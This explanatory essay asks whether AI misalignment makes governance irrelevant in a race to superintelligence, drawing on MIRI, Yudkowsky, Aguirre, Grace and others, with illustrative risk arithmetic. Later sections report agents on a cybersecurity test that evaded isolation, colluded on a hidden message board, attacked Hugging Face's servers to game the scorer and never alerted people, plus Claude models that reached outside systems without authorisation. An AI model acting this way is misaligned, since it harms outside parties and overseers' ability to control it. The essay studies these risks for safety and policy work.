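# Does Misaligned AI Make Governance Irrelevant in a Race to Superintelligence?

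## What does it mean to say that misalignment makes governance irrelevant?

The leading AI companies say they want to build artificial intelligence that can do anything a person can do. Some researchers expect such systems to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has a reliable method for making a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Some people therefore argue that if no company or government could control such a system, it makes no difference which of them builds it first or which rules they follow. Others answer that rules matter most while the technical problem is unsolved, because rules determine whether anyone builds a superintelligence, how soon and how carefully.

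Part of this disagreement is about words. "Governance is irrelevant" can mean at least four things, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Basic terms

*Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses a working definition of superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people in almost every field they care about. That is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

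*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it can do so without malfunctioning. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the study of AI policy, mentions a program that learned to race a boat in a computer game. Its developers wanted it to race well, but their training rewarded points, and the program found that it could score very well by driving in circles. Dafoe describes such a system as "too clever" because it finds a solution that nobody intended, whereas older kinds of accident happen because the machine is "too dumb" for its task.

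A boat going round in a game harms no one, and its developers could see the problem and change the reward. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on smarter-than-human AI since 2000, describes a deeper difficulty. The boat's developers picked the wrong target, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting any particular target into a system at all. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training for many different reasons. MIRI compares this to human appetite. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because developers who cannot put a chosen goal into a system cannot give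 it even a badly chosen one.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference between costly and impossible matters because institutions still have work to do only if recovery is possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on that difference.

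Bengio and colleagues distinguish misalignment from loss of control, though people often treat them as one thing. They say misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a system would also need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause humanity to lose control without any AI system gaining control of anything. If that is right, governance would still have a role in preventing loss of control even if alignment were completely solved.

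*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts the possibilities by duration, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His model is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

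Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

The guide is not persuaded, mainly because a single project would have to contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's tools did nearly all of the staff's work, the same 10% gain would make the next improvement arrive almost 10% faster. The speed of takeoff therefore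 depends heavily on how much AI research is done by AI, and MIRI points out that developers already use AI to speed up that research.

A *race* is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up because it fears that a rival will build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his scenario, democratic allies and authoritarian states both abandon caution and rush through the most dangerous stretch of development.

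### Three jobs of governance

Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, defines governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. He adds a normative sense, the aspiration that these should promote good decisions. The definition covers legislation, treaties and even a company's own rule about when to stop training a model.

Something that broad can hardly be relevant or irrelevant as a whole, so it helps to separate three jobs that it does.

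*Rules on who builds*, such as export controls on advanced chips, are meant to determine which company or country leads. Better security at American AI laboratories can serve the same purpose. Aschenbrenner thinks that without it, China has a clear path to being competitive.

*Limits on development* control whether, how fast and how carefully anyone builds advanced AI. They range from required testing before release to an agreed slowdown to a ban.

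*Rules on use* determine who directs a working AI system and who benefits from it. They cover several of the dangers Dafoe describes. Labour's share of income could fall and inequality rise, or a government could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make itself almost impossible to remove. Either could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

The same policy can serve more than one of these purposes. A register of advanced chips would help one country keep the chips from another, and it would also help both countries check that neither was breaking an agreement to halt. Whether an argument about misalignment applies to a policy therefore depends on what the policy is for.

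### Where the ideas come from

The claim of irrelevance rests on two ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the earlier writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Dafoe's agenda lists both ideas among the early insights of AI safety research. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an intelligent system could pursue any set of values, so greater intelligence does not bring better goals. *Instrumental convergence* is the expectation that systems with very different goals will have the same reasons to acquire power and resources and to keep their goals from being changed. Together, these ideas suggest that a misaligned superintelligence, whoever built it, would not correct its own goals and would resist anyone who tried to correct them.

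Dafoe drew a different conclusion from the same premises. His 2018 agenda cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the danger that people might build superhuman AI "not fully aligned with human values", and lists this as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside totalitarianism, great-power war and the erosion of values through competition. He thought that the right institutions could radically reduce all four. He assigned the technical questions of how to build AI to AI safety, and the institutions and contexts around the builders to governance. Governance, in his view, should secure what those builders need, including incentives, training, resources and time. At least one influential early account of the field therefore made it part of governance's task to give alignment researchers a chance to succeed.

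The agenda also contains a rough scale of how hard safety might be. Preventing catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system at the easy end and 10–100% in the middle. At the hard end it costs more than the development itself, and Dafoe compares the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. He expected that a steep trade-off between safety and performance would make the governance problem "much harder to solve" and might require more extreme solutions. This view is pessimistic about governance if alignment is hard, but it doesn't imply that governance would no longer matter.

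Yudkowsky himself is more pessimistic. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* would count any strategy as a success if it gave a significant chance that anyone survives, and he judges even that too difficult. He does not call alignment impossible in principle. He thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, would probably be enough, but people today do not have that textbook. When survival is the only test, arguments about which nation or moral outlook should prevail start to seem unimportant, and it is easy to move from there to the slogan that governance is irrelevant.

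### Four versions of the claim

The slogan covers four separate claims.

| Claim | Content | Governance it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Winner claim | It does not matter who builds superintelligence first | Rules on who builds |
| Values claim | The question of whose values the AI should serve is moot | Rules on use |
| Speed claim | Takeoff would be too fast for institutions to act | All three jobs, but only once takeoff has begun |
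| Priority claim | Governance work deserves low priority until researchers solve alignment | All three jobs, starting now |

MIRI applies the winner claim to any builder. *The Problem* predicts the same result whether superintelligence comes from a private company or a military, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship, if it arrives by anything like present methods. Whoever builds a powerful technology ordinarily has it and can use it against rivals, but a builder would not have a superintelligence in this sense if nobody could steer it. As the essay puts it, "the ASI has you" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thinks a healthy lead for the democracies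 would give them a margin of safety during takeoff.

The values claim appears in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They call the question moot "at present" because developers cannot get any particular goals into an AI, so disagreement about the ideal goals changes nothing. They write that they would love to have this problem, and their tentative answer, *Coherent extrapolated volition*, would direct an AI to work out where people would converge if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. But they want the subject kept out of current policy, because arguing over who gets to direct a superintelligence treats it as a prize, and a government that believes in the prize will race for it. The values claim would no longer hold once developers learned to aim their systems.

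The speed claim is different because it does not depend on misalignment. If takeoff lasted hours or days, no parliament, treaty body or company board could find out what was happening, meet and act before it was over, even if the system served its developers faithfully. The claim also covers only what institutions do during takeoff. A testing requirement or a cap on computing power adopted five years earlier would already have had its effect, good or bad.

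All of these are claims about how the world works. The priority claim is a recommendation about where to put money and people, so it has the most practical weight. For about two decades, MIRI's own work roughly matched the priority claim. According to MIRI (2025), its December fundraising appeal, from 2000 to around 2022 the organisation focused mainly on technical research on how to build such AI without catastrophe.

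### Why none of the four follows from another

The winner claim and the values claim are usually made together, since both start from the premise that nobody can steer a superintelligence. But one can be true without the other. If alignment worked and every possible builder had agreed by treaty to give its system the same goals, it would matter little who won, but the choice of goals would matter enormously. If instead nobody could choose a system's goals, the question of whose values to load would be moot. It could still matter which laboratory was ahead, if one would stop at a clear sign of danger and its rival would not. MIRI allows that cautious projects may halt voluntarily, but replies that this does not stop the incautious ones. That is a point about competition and has to be argued separately from the point about goals.

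Neither claim settles how fast takeoff would be. A superintelligence that emerged over thirty years could be as misaligned as one that emerged over a weekend. A fast takeoff also doesn't support the winner claim by itself. If the system were aligned, a fast takeoff would give its builder an overwhelming advantage within days, and who won would matter more than in almost any other scenario.

The remaining step, to the priority claim, is the one that matters in practice. If the winner claim and the values claim are both entirely true, they undercut rules on who builds superintelligence, so far as those rules aim to put the right party in charge, and they make rules on its use premature. But they do not weaken the case for limits on development. If anything, they strengthen it, because if every builder would cause the same disaster, the goal should be that nobody builds. Adding the speed claim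 mainly changes the timetable, since limits would then have to be in place before takeoff started. MIRI reasons this way when it argues that a policy of "wait and see" is probably not survivable, because AI is moving fast and nobody can predict where the point of no return lies.

The priority claim needs a further premise, for example that limits on development cannot work while companies and states compete, or that alignment research will succeed in time without help from policy. Either could be true, but both are empirical claims about politics and research, and neither follows from misalignment. The priority claim also doesn't imply that it is unimportant who wins, since someone may give governance work a low priority because they think it is crowded or hopeless and still believe that the winner matters a great deal.

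The best-known proponents of the winner and values claims have rejected the priority claim. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It therefore moved policy, communications and technical governance ahead of alignment work. Its stated aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced general systems) worldwide. As a first step, *The Problem* calls for an "off switch": governments would identify the relevant parties, track the hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could halt it if they chose. According to the essay, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term.

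The position has not softened since. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and pointed to the calls for an international agreement to prohibit it. MIRI's governance team has published a draft of such an agreement. MIRI projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for a research line that covers most of its governance work. It continues to do alignment research on a small scale.

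## If superintelligence is misaligned, does it matter who builds it?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect a superintelligence to take after its makers misunderstand how AI training works. People who want their own side to win the race usually do expect this, and assume that a democracy's system would serve democratic ends and a conscientious laboratory's system would be safe. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

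Their argument has three premises: developers cannot put chosen goals into an AI, they cannot learn how by trial and error, and they could not correct a superintelligence that turned out to have the wrong goals. Each premise rules out one way a builder's good intentions could affect the outcome.

### The three premises

The first premise is that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which is the problem of inner alignment. Developers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a neural network (a very large set of numbers) until its outputs score well. MIRI calls the result "grown" and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, who compares this work to designing the principle of evolution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which MIRI considers the most important alignment technique in use, developers train a model to give answers that human raters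 would approve. But raters cannot judge a plan they do not understand, and a model can learn to behave as they approve without acquiring the goals they want. MIRI's example is a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer because it connects certain acts with the whip, but does not care whether the trainer lives. The leading developers all use much the same methods, so a developer with good aims has no better way to instil them in an AI than anyone else.

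When engineers don't understand something well, they usually cope by failing and trying again. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that this won't work for superintelligence, in a passage that Adler's review of the book quotes at length. The passage describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it on the first attempt.

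Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, draws his comparisons from spaceflight. In 1982 engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its failing battery. The lander's designers had foreseen the need for remote repairs, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander. Yudkowsky also doubts how much safe tests can reveal. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because an intelligent thief knows that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

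The premise about correction rests on instrumental convergence. To finish a long and difficult task, a system must keep finding ways around obstacles, and MIRI points out that these include people who want to switch it off or change its goal. The system would therefore have reason to resist them even without a survival instinct. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, which comes to about two hundred years of thought a week. It grants that experiments would slow such a nation down, but still expects it to beat humanity as a modern army would beat a medieval one. The system would have other reasons to fight, because people use resources that it could use and might build a rival superintelligence. Even if it ignored them, rapidly multiplying machinery could make the Earth too hot to live on within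 months.

If all this is right, the builder's intentions don't affect the outcome, and being careful wouldn't help much either. Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had safety manuals, which they neglected. AI developers have no such manual, as the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement observes.

The first premise alone would not show that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. Even if companies could not choose their systems' goals, one that could reliably notice a bad goal and switch the system off would still be a much better builder than one that could not.

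### Why "aligned to whom?" is moot for now

The values claim rests on the first premise: while nobody can aim a superintelligence, nobody's choice of target has any effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that talk of a prize starts a race. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they therefore advise world leaders to first decide whether to rush ahead, and only then discuss what to do with a safe superintelligence. They describe the technology as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp".

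This objection holds even if misalignment isn't nearly certain. If the risk were only 50%, talk of a prize could still make everyone hurry. The objection also explains an odd feature of their tentative answer, coherent extrapolated volition. They would work from the wishes of all living humans, though they don't claim that this is the ideal group. They choose it because it is the obvious group for people who disagree about everything else to settle on, and because it gives nobody a reason to race.

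The subject may be harder to postpone than they suggest. They don't want a permanent halt, and as Adler notes, they hope humanity will build superintelligence once it knows how to direct it. A government that joins a halt will want to know who decides when it ends and whose system comes next, and it may refuse to sign without an answer. "Moot" fairly describes the choice of goals for a machine nobody can direct, but it fits less well for the negotiations needed to stop people building one.

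### A race that no human group wins

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks that a race to AGI can end in only four ways:

- Agreement or outside force stops it.
- One party gets there first and stops all the others.
- The racers destroy one another's capacity to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

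Aguirre argues that building an obedient AGI first, as racers hope to do, would not be enough, because the winner would also have to prevent everyone else from building one. Its rivals, some of them with nuclear weapons, would foresee their own disempowerment and try to steal or destroy the system before it was ready. If several parties instead kept racing, haste would weaken their control until the AI systems were in charge. Unless the parties agree to stop, he concludes, the race ends in catastrophic conflict or in a world where "AI, and not any human group, is the winner".

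Aguirre expects control to fail for a somewhat different reason than MIRI does. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast, and then to imagine a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not follow what the company did, let alone direct it. On this view, even a system with a sincere instruction to obey would be beyond human control. Aguirre is also less certain that the result would be bad. He writes that a superintelligence might treat people well, but that people would no longer have the choice.

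Aguirre supports the fern comparison by citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he states roughly as saying that a controller needs as many dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. In that form the rule is too strong. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking its air molecules, because it has to respond only to what affects the temperature. Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. The comparison still makes it plausible that people could not supervise a superintelligence in detail, but it does not show that they could have no influence over its aims.

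Another gap in the case against winning is that rivals can attack only if they find out in time. If takeoff lasted a few weeks and the leader's system obeyed, the leader might win, and it would matter a great deal who that was. Aguirre would answer that the system is unlikely to obey, so his argument, like MIRI's, depends on how probable misalignment is.

### An illustration with numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that probability. The figures are an illustration and not an estimate of anything.

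Suppose that two builders, A and B, are competing. The future is worth 1 if A builds an aligned superintelligence, 0.5 if B does, and 0 if the system is misaligned, whoever built it. Write *a* for the chance that A's system would be misaligned and *b* for the chance that B's would be. Then:

gain from A winning instead of B = (1 − *a*) × 1 − (1 − *b*) × 0.5

We can also consider a future in which nobody builds superintelligence for now, and assume it is worth 0.6. In that future, the world carries on with weaker AI and may build superintelligence later.

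| Risk if A builds | Risk if B builds | Expected value, A builds | Expected value, B builds | Gain if A wins instead of B | Gain if nobody builds instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.59 |

When both builders face a 99% risk, a victory by A rather than B adds only 0.005. A's success is still worth twice as much as B's, but either builder would succeed only one time in a hundred. Reducing A's risk from 99% to 98% would add 0.01, twice as much as making A the winner. At 50% risk, who wins still matters, because A's victory adds 0.25, half of what it would add if there were no risk.

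The row with unequal risks poses the biggest problem for the winner claim. If A's risk is 20% and B's is 60%, A's victory adds 0.6, which is more than it would add if alignment were solved. Only 0.2 of this would remain if A were as risky as B. The other 0.4 comes from A being safer, so someone with no preference between the two sides' values should still want A to win.

If A and B carry the same risk of misalignment, not building is better than a win by A once that risk passes 40%. At 60%, stopping A is worth 0.2, the same as having A win instead of B. Above 60%, whether anyone builds matters more than who does, and at 99% it matters 118 times as much. This is why people who think misalignment is nearly certain spend so little time on which country is ahead.

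A person who prefers A also can't simply choose A, because a race gives A only some chance, *q*, of winning. With risks of 20% for A and 60% for B, the race has an expected value of 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which is better than not building only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If hurrying raised A's risk from 20% to 40%, even a certain victory would be worth no more than not building superintelligence.

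Two of the assumed values are questionable. Someone who expects a world without superintelligence to stagnate might value it at 0.1 instead of 0.6, and would then prefer it to a win by A only if the risk were above 90%. Setting misalignment at 0 also implies that nothing could be worse. Someone who thinks B's rule would be far worse than extinction, at −100 on this scale, would value A winning rather than B at about 1 even if both risks were 99%. That person could accept MIRI's view of the danger and still care most about who wins.

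### When the conclusion holds

The claim that it doesn't matter who wins the race holds only if misalignment is close to certain, the risk is about the same for every builder, and the result is irreversible.

The argument that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence depends mainly on every builder's risk being close to 100%. Equal risks alone are not enough, as the row for 50% shows. If every builder's risk is at least 99%, the risks can differ by at most one percentage point. Equality is still worth stating separately, because people often estimate the danger for the field as a whole and then apply that figure to each company. An average risk of 90% across ten laboratories is compatible with one being much safer than the rest.

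Misaligned outcomes are valued at zero, whoever builds the system, because they are assumed to be irreversible. Suppose instead that A would catch and fix half of its failures in time and B would fix none. If an aligned system is worth 1 when A builds it and 0.5 when B does, and 99% of systems are initially misaligned, A's expected value rises from 0.01 to 0.505 while B's stays at 0.005. The gain from A winning is then 0.5, the same as if there were no risk of misalignment.

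Judging how close the real risk is to certainty requires evidence from experiments and actual systems. The objections below concern the logic, and each relaxes one or more of these conditions.

### A careful builder might face a lower risk

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will and the time it allows for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for this work and a slow, controlled takeoff. The United States government might secure a lead of one to three years, and a leading company might have two to nine months. In a worse case, a small team has limited computing power inside a company that mostly doesn't care. If time spent on safety reduces the risk, it matters whether the builder has that time and uses it. Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead also depends on this. The reduction need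 not be large. If A's risk fell from 99% to 90% while B's stayed at 99%, the gain from A's victory would rise to 0.095, nineteen times the original figure.

Yudkowsky replies that care is useful only to people who know what to be careful about. He argues that aerospace engineers would refuse to apply their methods to a contagious virus that stops ageing, because those methods start from a design that should work according to established science, and nobody has one for such a virus. He thinks nobody has one for superintelligence either. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one and many have reasons to oversell their own. It suspects the work could take several generations of researchers.

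This is a good answer to anyone who expects a few months' lead to make the difference. It is weaker against someone who expects a ten-year lead to do so, and MIRI's own case for a long delay assumes that time helps. Unlike reckless engineers, Yudkowsky's also turn the job down, and that difference matters. A builder willing to refuse would be preferable to its rivals even if none of them could ever build superintelligence safely, as long as the rivals could be stopped too. In the arithmetic, such a builder's value comes from making it more likely that nobody builds superintelligence.

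### Misalignment comes in degrees

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives reasons to doubt the illustration's assumption that every misaligned outcome is worthless. People's values differ even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range rather than a single point. An AI whose goals missed its developers' target but fell within that range would produce a future no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. It therefore matters how far the AI's goals are from the target, and nobody knows how far is too far.

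Grace thinks the distance between an AI's values and human values could be small. Yudkowsky once argued that value is fragile, because a future designed without one human concern, such as boredom, might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace answers that people leave things out when they list them from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but image models trained on photographs rarely do.

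If she is right, the builder's intentions roughly carry over, since a near miss ends up close to what the builder aimed for. Suppose a misaligned system from A still gave a future worth 0.4, and one from B gave 0.2. At a 99% risk of misalignment, A's victory would then add 0.203 instead of 0.005.

Grace acknowledges the main exception, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and good results in training would not be evidence that they were close to the intended ones. MIRI adds that a goal may be harmless in a weak system but lethal in one powerful enough to pursue it to an extreme.

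People also disagree about what a badly misaligned system would do. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that it would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way, because powerful agents often end up coexisting like this. MIRI replies that trade lasts only while an agent gains more from it than from force. Once people had cars, they no longer needed horses for work, and many of the surplus horses were made into glue. The argument for cooperation concerns agents of similar power, so it is more persuasive for systems near the human level than for a superintelligence.

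### Several AIs might check one another

The discussion so far has assumed a single superintelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, argues that the world must never let one AI be in a position to take over. The blog Bayesian Investor summarises the book's hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the United States constitution. *Could a company overpower nations* considers keeping several AI companies at the same level of capability so that none gains unaccountable power. If these writers are right, whether anyone is far ahead matters more than who comes first.

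Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to join forces. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also from their supplement, compares the arrangement to a city of sociopaths with a few children as its nominal rulers. The children benefit while the factions fight, and they can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky argues more formally that superintelligences could negotiate in enough detail to come close to a Pareto-efficient agreement, in which no party can do better without another doing worse. If none of them cared about people, he argues, they would all do better by using the Earth and its sunlight for something else.

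The argument is convincing if every system is misaligned. If even one cared about people, it would bargain on their behalf, and how much it got would depend on how powerful it was. So it would matter how many builders succeeded in aligning their systems, and what share of the world's computing power they had. *Could a company overpower nations* acknowledges that keeping companies evenly matched is in tension with preventing an AI takeover. One likely reason is that a company with close rivals has little time to spend on safety.

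### Developers might correct a weaker system

The usual plan for correcting a misaligned AI is to find the problem in systems that are too weak to defeat people, since few people hope to correct a superintelligence after it has won. A reader collected several statements of this view in the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects experiments to provide a lot of feedback about what works. Sam Marks suggests AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith thinks developers might catch systems attempting to take over, and could learn from failures that do not kill everyone.

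Yudkowsky accepts that developers will learn from weaker systems, but doubts they will learn enough. France studied the First World War closely and began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and France had no chance to build the line again. Several participants in the discussion concluded that the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and that no historical comparison can settle it. One of them pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked.

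A slower takeoff would leave more time to learn. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and only a little from individual brains. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would therefore still be far weaker than humanity as a whole. One commenter on MIRI's essay guessed that three years of work with near-human systems would make a takeover look about three times less likely. If that cut the risk from 90% to 30% for both builders, the gain from A's victory would rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

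Adler sees a problem with any plan to detect a failure and shut the system down, because the plan itself has to work the first time it is needed. The antenna on Viking 1 was part of such a plan. He is torn, because it seems that some plan of this kind should make things safer, but he would not want to bet everyone's life on it.

Even a good plan depends on developers being willing to carry it out. They have to look for the fault and then switch off a system that may be earning them a great deal of money while their competitors keep going. Some developers will be more willing to do this than others, so it matters who builds AI systems for as long as people can still correct them.

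## How strong is the evidence that advanced AI will be misaligned?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence about how one would behave is indirect. It consists of a theoretical argument about training, a record of current AI systems doing things their developers did not want, and the opinions of experts. To show that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, this evidence would have to establish that misalignment is close to certain, about equally likely for every builder, and irreversible. Misalignment could be a very serious risk even if it falls well short of that standard.

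### What training rewards

Suppose a developer trains a model on a common exercise in cybersecurity research, breaking into test computers. The developer hides a piece of text, called a flag, on a protected machine, and a scoring program awards a point if the model returns it. The developer wants the model to exploit one particular weakness, but the model could also learn to get the flag by any route that works, or to do whatever satisfies the scoring program. All of these tendencies earn the same points while the intended route works, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the model has learned. The difference appears only when the intended route fails, perhaps long after training.

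The theory also relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to give agents a reason to gain power. Grace illustrates it with a *utility maximiser*, an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, their goals are compatible in principle, because everything could be a red cube. But either project might fail for lack of energy, so each agent has a reason to take the energy before the other does.

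These arguments describe how a misaligned, power-seeking system could arise, but they don't establish how often training would produce one or whether its developers would notice in time. Answering those questions requires observing what AI systems do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, though they did not intend to write impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing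 this, according to Fortune (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board.

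They seem to have been trying mainly to pass the test. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they said that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

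This looks very much like what the theory predicts. Agents with impossible tasks pursued the score instead of what it was meant to measure, and they sought access and resources along the way. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By the model's count, 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, but other parts of the record agree with it.

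The agents also knew that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the behaviour elsewhere, and none did. A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative.

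These agents helped one another, and some even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Some people hope that several AI systems would instead keep one another in check. These agents were copies of just two models, however, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. Systems from rival companies, with different goals, might have less reason to help one another.

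The incident is weaker evidence about what a misaligned superintelligence would want. The agents often wrote about evading automated security checks but very little about hiding from people, and they seem to have had no goals beyond the test. Under the agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not examine the questions most useful for predicting how a stronger system would behave: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind the other 5%, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

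Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

To learn from a warning, people must be able to correct what they find, and the record here is mixed. Agents had already gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system on June 26. They used it so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI then paused some tests, dealt with the weakness and replaced the system, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next evening the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had removed one opportunity but not the agents' tendency to look for others. People eventually regained control, as Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and OpenAI later withdrew the main model. But agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems for several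 days after July 13.

### Similar cases elsewhere

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had this problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. An innocent explanation is therefore possible, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to a real company.

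Anthropic gave the US Congress roughly that explanation in a letter that blamed the configuration, not misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's complaint about the letter, which the company later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

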